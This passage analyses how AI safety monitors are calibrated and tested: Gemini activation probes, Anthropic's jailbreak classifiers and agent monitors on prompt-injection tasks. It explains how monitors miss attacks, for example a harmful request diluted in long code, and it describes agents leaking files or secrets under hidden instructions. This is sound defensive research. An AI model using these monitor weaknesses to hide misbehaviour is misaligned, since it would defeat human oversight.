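The two linear probes have similar false-positive rates on short harmless prompts, at 1.05% and 1.01%. They share the same form and kind of training, and differ only in how they combine the token scores. On long harmless prompts, the probe that takes a maximum raises 27 times as many false alarms as the other.

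Every probe in the table that takes a maximum flagged a larger share of the long harmless prompts than of the short ones, while both probes that average over the whole prompt flagged a smaller share. Longer input can reduce false positives in other detectors too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding harmless Wikipedia documents to safe queries lowered the overall false-positive rate of language models used as safety filters. The paper suggests the filters may associate informational text with safe content.

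The size of the rise depends heavily on how the probe was trained. When scored by the MultiMax rule, a probe trained with rolling means flagged 1.85% of the long harmless prompts, the one trained with MultiMax flagged 7.76%, and the one trained with attention flagged 43.97%. The last figure is probably so high because attention training does little to keep a token's score down if the token gets almost no weight. The MultiMax rule ignores the weights, so that token can decide the outcome.

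The team selected the rolling-means probe for further experiments. It flagged 10 of the 812 long prompts. If its true rate on long prompts were still 0.7%, it would flag ten or more about 6% of the time, so its rise from 0.7% to 1.23% could be chance. The 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 667 of the 812, which is far too many to be chance.

Even a small share of long prompts can noticeably raise the overall false-positive rate of a probe like that. If one harmless prompt in a hundred were this long, the rate would be 1.9% instead of 1.12%, and the long prompts would cause more than 40% of the false alarms.

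### Why use a maximum at all?

The two averaging probes have very low false-positive rates on long prompts because they hardly ever flag a long prompt, even when it is an attack. Their miss rates are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the linear mean probe caught two and the attention probe caught 28. The paper's table of counts lists 1,718 long attacks, apparently from before the team removed prompts that overlapped with the training data.

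Suppose an attacker puts a 200-token request into 900,000 tokens of ordinary code. If the request's tokens score +5 and all the others score −1, the mean score is −0.9987. The request's tokens would have to score about 4,500 each to raise the mean to zero.

Attention weights could in principle solve this problem by giving the code almost no weight. In a 1,000-token prompt, the 200 tokens of the request get half the total weight if each has four times the weight of an ordinary token. In the 900,000-token prompt, each would need about 4,500 times the weight, and training on short prompts doesn't require a probe to learn such a large difference. The paper says that the attention probe suffers from "overtriggering" on long inputs, but in its results the probe raised no false alarms and missed 88% of the attacks.

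Taking a maximum avoids this dilution, which is why *Speculative Probing* (2026) uses MultiMax as a baseline. But the paper reports accuracy on balanced test sets, which combines false positives and false negatives, so its results don't show how often MultiMax flags long harmless text.

Results from another task offer some evidence that maxima become more useful as text gets longer. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tests ways to detect false statements in language models' answers. On one model, the maximum's AUC was 8.1 percentage points higher than the mean's with answers of up to 256 tokens, and 12.1 points higher with answers of up to 1,024. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The prompts and the proportion of false answers also differed between the two settings, and the researchers say they can't attribute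 the change to length alone.

Kramár and colleagues also caught long attacks without a maximum, by training an attention probe on long prompts as well as short ones. The probe flagged 1.17% of the long harmless prompts and missed 1.34% of the long attacks, but adding the long prompts raised the training cost 22-fold.

### How much of the problem is the threshold?

The 43.97% and 82.14% rates depend on the chosen thresholds, and higher thresholds would lower them. The paper's appendix repeats the test with a validation score that weights a false positive on ordinary prompts fifty times as heavily as a missed attack, instead of ten times. With that score, MultiMax on attention flagged 3.82% of the long harmless prompts and missed only 2.16% of the long attacks, but its miss rate on short prompts rose from 8.35% to 24.13%.

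The higher weight did not help every probe. For a 20-head version of the rolling-means probe scored by the MultiMax rule, also covered in the appendix, the false-positive rate fell from 0.4% to 0.21% on short prompts but rose from 6.53% to 19.33% on long ones. Changing a single probe's threshold can't cause this, because it can't move the two rates in opposite directions. The new weights must have led the team to keep a different seed. So two training runs of one design, both chosen for doing well on short prompts, had false-positive rates on long prompts that differed threefold. The 82.14% also comes from a single seed, and another seed might give a much lower or higher figure.

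A more direct remedy is to set the threshold using complete long inputs. *E-valuator* (2025) does this for a monitor that checks AI agents for signs that they will fail a task. Like *TMT*, it takes each complete run's highest score and sets the threshold at a percentile of those scores. It uses only successful runs, where any alarm would be false. For the Gemini probes, the same method would use the highest score from each long harmless prompt.

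Calibrating a threshold on the maximum score over a whole prompt takes few harmless prompts. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two ways to calibrate a monitor that checks an image generator at each of $T$ steps. For a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, setting one threshold on the maximum score over all steps requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ harmless runs. Dividing the allowed rate equally among the steps and setting a threshold for each requires at least $T/\alpha - 1$. With 18 steps and a 5% rate, the minimums are 19 and 359 runs. If each token is treated as a step, a 1% rate on 900,000-token prompts would require at least 99 prompts with the first method and about 90 million with the second.

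A single threshold high enough for long prompts would miss more short attacks. The team could avoid that by using separate thresholds for short and long prompts, since the detector can measure each prompt's length.

### What independent tokens would predict

The formula for independent blocks in the calibration example also applies here. If a long prompt behaved like $m$ independent short prompts joined together, and the detector took a plain maximum, its false-positive rate would be

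$$1 - (1 - p)^m,$$

where $p$ is the rate on short prompts. The paper doesn't give the lengths of its short harmless prompts, but it describes the short attacks as under 10,000 tokens. If the harmless ones were 10,000 tokens long, $m$ would be 90, and if they were 1,000, it would be 900.

The last column of the table gives the number of independent short prompts that would produce the rate observed on long ones.

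| Probe | Predicted, $m = 90$ | Predicted, $m = 900$ | Observed | Equivalent $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling means | 47% | 99.8% | 1.23% | 1.8 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 60% | almost 100% | 13.55% | 14 |
| MultiMax | 24% | 93% | 7.76% | 27 |
| MultiMax on attention | 82% | almost 100% | 43.97% | 31 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 64% | almost 100% | 82.14% | 153 |

For most of the probes, treating the pieces of a long prompt as independent predicts far too many false alarms, even if the short prompts are assumed to be very long. The pieces resemble one another. A repository of page-layout code may have no high-scoring tokens in any file, while a network scanner may have them in nearly every file. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* describes the same kind of dependence between neighbouring steps of an image generator.

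The 20-head probe exceeds the prediction for $m = 90$. Its short prompts may be shorter than 10,000 tokens, and an average of about 5,900 would make the formula fit. Its heads can also combine high scores from different parts of the prompt, which the formula ignores. The equivalent numbers therefore apply only to these probes on these prompts, and using them to correct a capped test of another detector would be a mistake.

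### Length or content?

The long prompts differ from the short ones in content as well as length. They contain whole repositories, and a probe might flag that code even in a short excerpt. That much source code can also contain a lot of the specialist vocabulary that misled the probes in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. Activations may also change late in a very long input, so the same line of code might score higher at position 800,000 than at position 800.

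The moving-average probe flagged 75.41% of the multi-turn conversations, which are harmless discussions of security, but only 13.55% of the million-token coding prompts. The 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 9.84% of the conversations and 82.14% of the coding prompts. Length alone can't explain both patterns, which show how much content can matter.

The study still resembles a test of a token cap when the long prompts begin with the user's request. A cap that keeps only the first tokens would reduce such a prompt to the request, apart from a few formatting tokens, and the request's activations are the same in the short and long versions. But the published rates cover the 812 long prompts and all 33,132 short ones, with no separate rate for the 812 requests inside the long prompts. They also combine the long prompts that begin with the request and those that end with it.

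The missing experiment would apply several caps to the same long prompts. The testers would run Gemini once on each complete prompt, keep the probe and threshold fixed, and record each head's highest score within the first 1,000 tokens, the first 10,000, the first 100,000 and so on. Adding these maxima across the heads would give the MultiMax score under each first-token cap. The testers could also draw random tokens from the same scores. Since every cap would use the same 812 prompts, any difference from the uncapped rate would come from the tokens the cap removed.

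To predict the cap's error on other traffic, the testers would need to measure it on these prompts and also learn why the removed tokens triggered alarms. They could fill the same length with different material, such as fresh repositories, one repository repeated many times, or ordinary prose. If fresh code raised the rate and repeated code didn't, the number of distinct passages would matter more than length. Moving one file from the start of the prompt to the end would test the effect of position.

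*LongGuard* (2026) uses a design of this kind to study missed attacks in safety filters. The researchers place harmful passages in inputs of 250 to 32,000 tokens and vary the type of passage, its position and the surrounding text. In one version they fill the remaining space with harmless text, and in the other they repeat the harmful passage. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of input length from the effect of the share of harmful text. For false positives, the same design would need harmless passages known to trigger the probe, and the 667 long prompts that the 20-head MultiMax probe flagged would be a good place to look.

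## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers: test conversations and production traffic

The Gemini probes score a finished prompt. Anthropic's detectors also read the reply as its model Claude writes it, and an alarm stops the reply. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a version called Constitutional Classifiers++. It looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse, in this case with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic set most of the paper's thresholds on one collection of conversations, then measured how often the systems flagged real traffic. The flag rates on the test conversations and on real traffic differ by enough to hide the error from a token cap.

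### One flag ends the reply

The system has two stages. A linear probe reads Claude's activations throughout every exchange, meaning the user's input and the reply. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a second classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange as well. The final score is

$$0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}},$$

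and the system refuses if this is too high.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who described the first generation of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers*, point out that a detector can't reverse a decision to stop a reply, because the user never sees the rest. If it wrongly alarms at token 700 of a 3,000-token reply, the user loses the remaining 2,300 tokens, even if they would have been harmless. So the false-positive rate that users experience is the any-alarm rate.

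For a detector like this, a first-token cap can never add an alarm, even if the detector doesn't take a maximum. The detector decides at each token using only the text so far, so the cap leaves its early decisions unchanged and removes the later ones. In the worked case, a 512-token cap overstated the false-positive rate of a detector that averaged the whole rollout. If that detector had instead checked its running average after every token and stopped at the first crossing, the 1.2% of rollouts above the threshold at token 512 would have ended in refusal by then, with or without the cap.

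Each stage has its own any-alarm rate, and a first-token cap would understate both. An alarm from the probe triggers the second look, which uses some of Anthropic's compute. If the final score raises an alarm, the user doesn't get a reply.

The paper counts refusals per query, and a conversation can contain many queries. If each of 20 harmless queries has a 0.05% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal in the conversation is between 0.05% and 1%, by the same bounds that Gao gives for tokens.

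### Smoothing out isolated spikes

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the probe's training to stop a single odd token from ending a reply. The first is the 16-token average mentioned earlier, which combines each token's score $z_t$ with the 15 before it:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

Suppose ordinary tokens score −4, jargon scores +3 and the threshold is 0. At least ten of the 16 tokens in the window must be jargon for their average to cross the threshold. If the other 15 tokens were ordinary, a single token would have to score above 60. In use, the probe replaces the window's average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

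Smoothing also makes alarms come in runs, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. Nine jargon tokens in a row cause no alarm, but ten cause seven consecutive alarms and sixteen cause thirteen. A moving average that gives the newest token 10% of the weight behaves similarly, and sixteen jargon tokens in a row cause eleven alarms.

As in the worked case, such runs help a random-token cap but do almost nothing for a first-token cap. A random-token cap that kept one smoothed score in sixteen would catch about 57% of the thirteen-alarm runs.

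The second change is to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The training labels cover whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless text and only one of them turn harmful. A loss that treated all tokens equally would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss by

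$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}},$$

so the most alarming parts of an exchange count most. Take a harmless exchange with 999 smoothed scores of −4 and one of +3. The single high score gets 52% of the weight, and the loss is about 1.60, against 0.02 if all the scores counted equally. The probe therefore learns mainly from the places where it came closest to a false alarm, which suits a system that refuses after one.

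Either change alone let the probe catch more jailbreaks at the same flag rate, and the two together worked best. Windows of about 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. The paper doesn't report how many false alarms came from isolated spikes, so the evidence that the changes suppress those false alarms is indirect.

With the weighted loss, one passage can still determine the outcome. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, an April 2026 paper co-written by several Anthropic researchers, instead trains the probe on the average score of the eight highest-scoring windows. For harmless exchanges, it adds a penalty when the high scores vary a lot, which discourages sharp peaks.

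The paper reports that this raised the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55% over earlier streaming probes, but doesn't make clear whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. Its detailed comparisons use a score that averages the true-positive rate over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving more weight to the low end. On biology conversations, with probes on the model Llama 3.1, Cunningham and colleagues' design scored 65.4%. Adding only the penalty raised the score to 69.0%, using only the top eight windows raised it to 78.8%, and doing both raised it to 82.2%. On chemistry the gain was much smaller, from 78.9% to 81.7%.

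The top eight windows can all come from one sentence, because eight adjacent windows cover only 23 tokens. The top-eight rule also applies only in training. When the probe is in use, a single high enough value of the moving average still flags the exchange, so a token cap still understates the probe's false-positive rate.

Some false alarms also remain after the new training. The researchers had a language model write prompts around sensitive biological terms, such as crossword clues and requests to fix a typo, and kept the 448 that a second model rated as clearly innocent. Every probe they tried and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these than on the ordinary biology test. Their probe also did worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms, where many passages score high together. A test that kept only the opening of each conversation could miss many of those false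 alarms.

### Where the thresholds came from

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. They calibrated most thresholds on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The last column gives the share of queries in Anthropic's traffic that each system refused.

| System | How the researchers set the thresholds | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation, with separate classifiers for input and output | 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat | 0.073% |
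| Exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the input | 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers | Second stage: 0.1% on WildChat when used alone. First stage: low enough to flag the vast majority of jailbreak attempts from internal tests | 0.036% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | The paper gives no target | 0.050% |

So 0.1% was not a target for either two-stage system as a whole. It may still be an upper bound for the cascade on WildChat, because if the second stage alone makes the final decision, the first stage can only prevent refusals that the second would have made. This doesn't hold for Constitutional Classifiers++. Its final score includes the probe's score, so a high probe score can cause a refusal in an exchange that the second classifier would have let through.

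The first two systems have the same target rate on WildChat, yet one refused almost twice as many production queries as the other. Part of the gap may come from differences in traffic, since the paper doesn't say that the systems ran on the same queries. The gap still means you can't multiply a WildChat rate by a fixed factor to get a production rate. The same problem appeared in the tests of probes, where the best probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, with thresholds set at 0.1% on WildChat.

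Those tests also used a token cap. The researchers write that they truncated "the datasets" to 20,000 tokens, but this comes at the end of a paragraph about some 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, and they don't say whether it includes the WildChat conversations. If they truncated only the jailbreaks, they could have missed some late detections, but the thresholds were unaffected. If they also truncated WildChat, the thresholds may be too low, and the refusal rate on complete WildChat conversations may be above 0.1%. The error would be small if few of those conversations run past 20,000 tokens. The paper mentions no such limit for production traffic, where people may well paste in much longer documents.

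### A month of production traffic

Anthropic tested Constitutional Classifiers++ on queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where the system scored live traffic but its flags had no effect on users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of those the probe escalated.

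A shadow deployment is a practical way to score every token. The probe reads each activation as Claude computes it, so it doesn't need stored activations or a sample of tokens. An alarm doesn't stop the reply, so the probe can also score the text that follows. This changes per-token rates, which would otherwise leave out everything after the first alarm, but not the any-alarm rate, because an exchange with one alarm already counts.

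The 0.05% is a flag rate, though, and includes jailbreaks that the system correctly caught, so the false-positive rate could be well below 0.05% and is at most very slightly above it. A million queries would produce 500 flags. If 100 of the queries were harmful and the system caught 80, the other 420 flags would be false, and the false-positive rate would be 0.042%. If 500 were harmful and it caught 400, the false-positive rate would be 0.01%. Somebody would have to read a sample of the flagged exchanges to tell these cases apart. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls 0.05% the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused.

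The summary also calls 0.050% an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%, but the two numbers measure different things. Sharma and colleagues took 5,000 random conversations from Claude's website and measured how much the classifiers increased the refusal rate compared with Claude alone. An increase of 0.38% is only 19 conversations, so chance alone could plausibly have put it anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.55%. They also counted conversations, which can include several queries, rather than single queries. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the previous generation refused 0.073% of production queries, and 0.050% is about 32% lower than that.

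Even that comparison is loose. According to the appendix, all four production rates come from the first week after deployment, which doesn't quite match the newest system's month of shadow running. The systems also guarded different Claude models in the paper's tests, and people may have used those models for different things.

### How different text can hide a cap's bias

The exchange classifier's refusal rate was 0.1% on WildChat and 0.038% in production. Somebody who saw only these two numbers might conclude that the test had been cautious and that users would see fewer refusals than planned. But a production rate below the test rate doesn't rule out a cap that hides alarms. The ratio between the two rates is a product:

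$$\frac{\text{production rate}}{\text{capped test rate}} = \frac{\text{full test rate}}{\text{capped test rate}} \times \frac{\text{production rate}}{\text{full test rate}}.$$

The first factor on the right is the cap's effect, which is always at least 1 for a first-token cap on a streaming detector. The second is the effect of moving from test text to production text, and it can be above or below 1.

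Suppose a team calibrates a classifier to a 0.1% false-positive rate on capped conversations, and the cap hides half the alarms. The rate on complete conversations is then 0.2%. If production text sets off alarms 0.38 times as often as the complete test conversations, the production rate is 0.076%. This is below the target, so the team has no reason to suspect the cap, although calibrating on complete conversations might have lowered the refusal rate to about 0.038%.

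Differences between test and production text can also make the cap's effect look larger than it is. If production text set off alarms three times as often as the test text, the team would find a rate of 0.6%, six times its target. The cap would account for a factor of two and the traffic for a factor of three, but the team couldn't work this out from the two rates it had measured.

As with the Gemini prompts, the team can separate the effects by comparing caps on the same text. With a streaming detector, the team only needs to record where the first alarm occurs in each flagged exchange. The share of all exchanges whose first alarm comes at or before token 1,000 is the rate that a 1,000-token cap would have measured. The same calculation works for any other cap that keeps only the start of each exchange. Cunningham and colleagues report only the overall rates, so their results don't show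 how much a cap would have lowered them.

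## Agent monitors judged by task: sampling attempts instead of tokens

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, for example by reading email or editing files. It may make several attempts at one task, and a monitor that checks every attempt can raise a false alarm on any of them. If testers run fewer attempts per task than the agent makes in use, they understate the share of harmless tasks that trigger an alarm, just as a token cap understates the false-positive rate per rollout. Gao works out this effect in an audit of agent monitors, which also includes a test where far too many false alarms had a different cause.

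### Ten attempts at one task

The main experiment uses AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in which an agent works for a user and an attacker has hidden instructions in something the agent reads. A user might ask for a summary of a Slack channel where one message tells the agent to forward private files. The agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model with 7 billion parameters. Gao ran the agent ten times on each task with different random seeds, so it could obey the hidden instructions in some attempts and ignore them in others. The monitor scores each attempt after the agent has read the hidden instructions but before it acts, to predict whether it will obey.

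The unit is one task, meaning one user request paired with one attack, together with all its attempts. An attempt is safe if the agent doesn't carry out the attacker's goal. If $Z$ is the highest score among a task's safe attempts and $t$ is the threshold, the safe-attempt any-alarm rate is

$$R_0 = \Pr(Z > t).$$

This is the share of tasks with an alarm on at least one safe attempt, out of all tasks that have a safe attempt.

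Suppose the agent ignores the attack in eight attempts and obeys it in two. If the monitor flags one of the eight and one of the two, the task counts as both a false alarm and a detection. The two rates therefore differ from the usual false-positive and true-positive rates, for which each task is either harmful or harmless. Every task also contains a real attack, so some operators might want an alarm that counts as false in this test.

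### From one attempt to twenty

The earlier formula for independent blocks of text also applies to attempts. If each of $n$ safe attempts has an independent probability $p$ of causing a false alarm, they all pass without one with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$R_0 = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

At a 5% rate per attempt, this gives:

| Attempts per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

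Without independence, the bounds that Gao gives for tokens apply to attempts too. The task has an alarm whenever its first attempt does, so $R_0$ is at least $p$. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

$$p \le R_0 \le \min(1, np).$$

For ten attempts at 5%, the rate can be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

Attempts at the same task share a request and an attack, so some tasks are likely to trigger many more alarms than others. If half the tasks have a 1% chance of an alarm per attempt and the other half have 9%, the average is 5%. With ten attempts per task, 35.3% of tasks have at least one alarm, compared with 40.1% if every task had a 5% chance, because more of the alarms fall in the same tasks.

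The same problem arises when a monitor checks many steps of a single attempt. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, studied an agent that holds a secret, such as a software access token, while another agent keeps asking for it. A probe checks every call to the model, and its threshold flags 5% of calls in harmless development runs. In a test on new runs, the probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret, but stopping the agent at any alarm would have ended most of the harmless runs. The runs in which the other agent asked for the secret averaged about 20 checked calls. If each call independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 calls would have a 64% chance of at least one.

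An operator can reduce such interruptions by not reacting to single alarms. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company's coding agent hands decisions back to the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. If each of 20 actions had an independent 5% chance of being blocked, three blocks in a row would occur in only about 0.2% of sessions. But subsampling can make such a rule appear to trigger more often than it does. If blocked and allowed actions alternate, and the testers drop the two allowed actions that separate three blocked ones, the sample will wrongly show three blocks in a row.

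### Fewer attempts or fewer tasks

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each task when deployed, and a team can run 1,000 attempts in its test. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the true rate per task, meaning the chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts, is 40.1%.

| Test | Measured rate, on average | Typical scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, one attempt each | 5.0% | 0.7 points |
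| 200 tasks, five attempts each | 22.6% | 3.0 points |
| 100 tasks, ten attempts each | 40.1% | 4.9 points |

Leaving out whole tasks at random doesn't bias the false-positive rate, just as leaving out whole rollouts doesn't. Leaving out some of a task's attempts lowers the rate, as a token cap does, because it can remove the task's only false alarm but can't add one.

This argument holds only if the same tasks stay in the denominator, which isn't guaranteed in Gao's test. The monitor scores an attempt only if the agent reaches the hidden text. With one attempt per task, 48 test tasks had a score, and with ten attempts, 82 did. Dropping attempts can therefore drop tasks too, which can raise the measured rate.

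Suppose 50 tasks trigger an alarm on every attempt. Another 50 never do, and the agent reaches the hidden text in one out of ten attempts at those tasks. With ten attempts each, about 33 of the quiet tasks get a score, and the measured rate is about 61%. With one attempt each, about 5 do, and the rate is about 91%. Testers can avoid this difference by using the same list of tasks for every number of attempts and counting a task without a scored attempt as having no alarm.

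A team that has run enough attempts can work out the rate for any smaller number. If a task had $c$ alarms in $m$ attempts, the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts with at least one alarm is

$$1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

If two of ten attempts raise an alarm, for example, 77.8% of the possible sets of five attempts include at least one alarm. The average of this fraction over tasks is an unbiased estimate of the $k$-attempt rate if the attempts at each task are independent runs. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the formula, which it credits to Chen and others, to estimate how often a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. It also applies the formula to attacks that get past a model's safeguards.

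*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a theorem of Kolmogorov's to prove that no formula based on fewer than $k$ attempts gives an unbiased estimate of $1-(1-p)^k$ for every $p$. The average value of any formula based on $m$ attempts is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $m$. Since $1-(1-p)^k$ has degree $k$, the two can't match for every $p$ when $m < k$.

The team might instead estimate each task's alarm rate from five attempts and put it into the formula for ten. In the example, this gives 20.4% on average, which is about half the true rate and even lower than the 22.6% of tasks in which the team saw an alarm. The estimate is low mainly because 77% of tasks have no alarm in five attempts, and the formula gives those tasks a zero probability of an alarm in ten.

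Pooling all the attempts to estimate a single $p$ has the opposite problem because it ignores differences between tasks. For the mix of 1% and 9% tasks, it would give 40.1% instead of 35.3%.

As a compromise, Tironi, Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use the few attempts at each task to estimate how success rates vary across tasks, then calculate what would happen with more attempts. They tested this method on models answering maths and science questions, using five attempts per question to predict results for 60. On a set of 3,600 science questions, the method's average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for the question-by-question shortcut. On maths sets with 30 to 53 questions, the method's average error was between 4.8 and 6.6 points.

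These tests measured correct answers, so they don't show how well the method would predict false alarms. The method also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, which would be doubtful for an agent that remembers why its last attempt failed. Tironi and colleagues recommend the direct estimate whenever there are enough attempts.

### A threshold from the highest scores

To set a threshold for tasks, Gao takes the highest safe-attempt score from each of $m$ independent negative tasks. The threshold is the $r$-th highest of these maxima, and the monitor alarms only on scores above it. The calibration therefore already accounts for repeated attempts, and only $r$ remains to be chosen.

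Suppose the target is a rate of at most $\alpha$, and let $u$ be the score that a share $\alpha$ of all negative tasks exceed. The threshold is too low if it falls below $u$, which happens only if fewer than $r$ of the $m$ calibration tasks score above $u$. Each does so with probability $\alpha$, so the chance of a threshold that is too low is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{r-1}\binom{m}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{m-i}.$$

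Gao picks the largest $r$ for which this chance is at most 5%. With 100 tasks and a 10% target, the chance is 2.4% for the fifth-highest score and 5.8% for the sixth, so the fifth becomes the threshold.

The strictest available threshold is the highest score, $r=1$, for which the sum reduces to $(1-\alpha)^m$. For this to be at most 5%, the number of tasks must satisfy

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

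This gives the minimum of 59 mentioned earlier for a 5% target and 29 for a 10% target. With fewer, even the highest calibration score could easily be too low.

The method is older than language-model monitoring. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) use it for classifiers in general in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They also simulated the more obvious method of picking the lowest threshold that keeps the false-positive rate on the calibration data within the target. In 1,000 simulated data sets, about half of those thresholds had an actual false-positive rate above the 5% target. Safety engineers use the same minimum of 59 runs when they simulate an industrial device and treat the worst result as a limit. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) criticises this practice, partly because about one outcome in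 twenty can still lie beyond that limit.

A weaker guarantee needs fewer tasks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a monitor that flags an output if any step crosses the threshold. It compares controlling the false-alarm rate with high probability and controlling it only on average over possible calibration sets. By the paper's formula, average control at 5% needs 19 harmless outputs, the same minimum as for the image-generator monitor. With the highest of 19 scores as the threshold, the rate averages 5%, but it has a 38% chance of being higher. A company that calibrates one monitor and uses it for a year has the rate from a single calibration set, not the average, so the stronger guarantee is worth the extra 40 outputs.

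### Results in four settings

Gao applied the rule to four prediction problems:

- **Models Under Pressure**, the high-stakes conversations that McKenzie and colleagues studied, where each input is one unit.
- **LASR**, where the monitor predicts whether the model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request before it writes anything.
- **AgentDojo**, with ten attempts per task.
- **ST-WebAgentBench**, where the monitor predicts whether an agent using customer-management software will fail its task.

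The table gives results for the main activation monitor in each. The "expected" column is $r/(m+1)$, the average false-alarm rate if calibration and test units come from the same population.

| Setting | Calibration negatives | Target | Rank $r$ | Expected false alarms | Measured false alarms | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 5% | 1 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
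| | | 10% | 3 | 4.3% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| LASR | 372 | 5% | 12 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 71.9% |
| | | 10% | 28 | 7.5% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 5% | 2 | 2.0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| | | 10% | 5 | 5.0% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 5% or 10% | none | – | – | – |

The rule keeps the expected false-positive rate below the target, especially with few negatives. For a 10% target, the expected rate is 4.3% with 69 negatives and 7.5% with 372. More negatives therefore allow a lower threshold, which catches more positives.

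ST-WebAgentBench had too few negatives for either target. If the highest of its 23 scores had been used as the threshold, the true false-positive rate would have had a 31% chance of exceeding 5% and a 9% chance of exceeding 10%. Gao therefore set no threshold. Reporting a 0% false-positive rate for this monitor would be misleading, because a monitor with no threshold never raises a false alarm.

On AgentDojo, a second monitor averaged the activations over the whole request. Its AUC was 0.92 when each attempt counted separately. But at the 5% setting, it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the attack at least once. At the 10% setting, it detected four, with no false alarms.

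A monitor can have a high AUROC and still detect nothing, because AUROC depends on all pairs of safe and unsafe attempts, including easy ones far below the threshold. Suppose 5% of safe attempts score above every unsafe attempt, and the rest score below every unsafe attempt. The AUROC is then 0.95, but any threshold that flags fewer than 5% of safe attempts catches no unsafe ones. Counting by task requires an even higher threshold. If each task has ten safe attempts, the high-scoring ones could be spread over half the tasks, and the threshold would have to exceed most of their scores to keep the task-level false-positive rate at 5%.

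### Too many false alarms on AgentDojo

For the 10% target, Gao compared three main monitors on the 75 test tasks with a safe attempt. The monitor that reads activations raised false alarms on 14 tasks (18.7%), compared with an expected number of about four. The monitor that reads the visible text and the one that combines text and activations each raised false alarms on 15 (20.0%).

Gao planned ten attempts per task in both calibration and test, and took the maximum the same way in both, so this case differs from calibrating on capped data, which also leads to more false alarms in use than intended.

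The average number of scored attempts per task differed slightly, from 6.5 in calibration to 7.3 in the test, because the agent didn't always reach the hidden text. These averages include both safe and unsafe attempts. If the number of safe attempts differed in the same proportion and the attempts were independent, the expected rate would rise only from about 5.0% to 5.6%.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If calibration and test tasks came from the same population, the activation monitor would have had about a 0.17% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms. This calculation accounts for chance variation in the threshold but treats the tasks as independent. If several test tasks paired the same user request with different attacks, their scores would tend to be correlated, and an excess this large would be more likely.

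The most likely explanation is therefore that the calibration tasks didn't match the test tasks, which used different user requests. False alarms were also unevenly spread across tasks. At the 5% setting, the text monitor raised only two false alarms, both in Slack tasks. That is 14.3% of the Slack tasks with a safe attempt, compared with 2.7% overall. A different mix of tasks could therefore change the rate considerably, although the audit doesn't establish that this caused the excess at the 10% setting.

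If calibration had used too few attempts, running more attempts on the same tasks would solve the problem. Correcting a mismatch between calibration and use requires calibrating the monitor on tasks that resemble the ones it will be used on.

An alarm can stay within its target false-alarm rate when the new tasks resemble those used for calibration. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) built an alarm for an agent that operates a desktop computer. They calibrated the alarm on complete successful runs from OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks. With a 10% target, the measured false-alarm rate on OSWorld was 6.6%, and the alarm caught 42.3% of the agent's failures. They warn that their guarantee covers only tasks like those in the calibration set, so the alarm would need recalibrating for different tasks.

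### One, three, five and ten attempts

Gao also recalculated the AgentDojo results using only the first one, three or five attempts. The table shows the text monitor's results, with counts calculated from the published rates.

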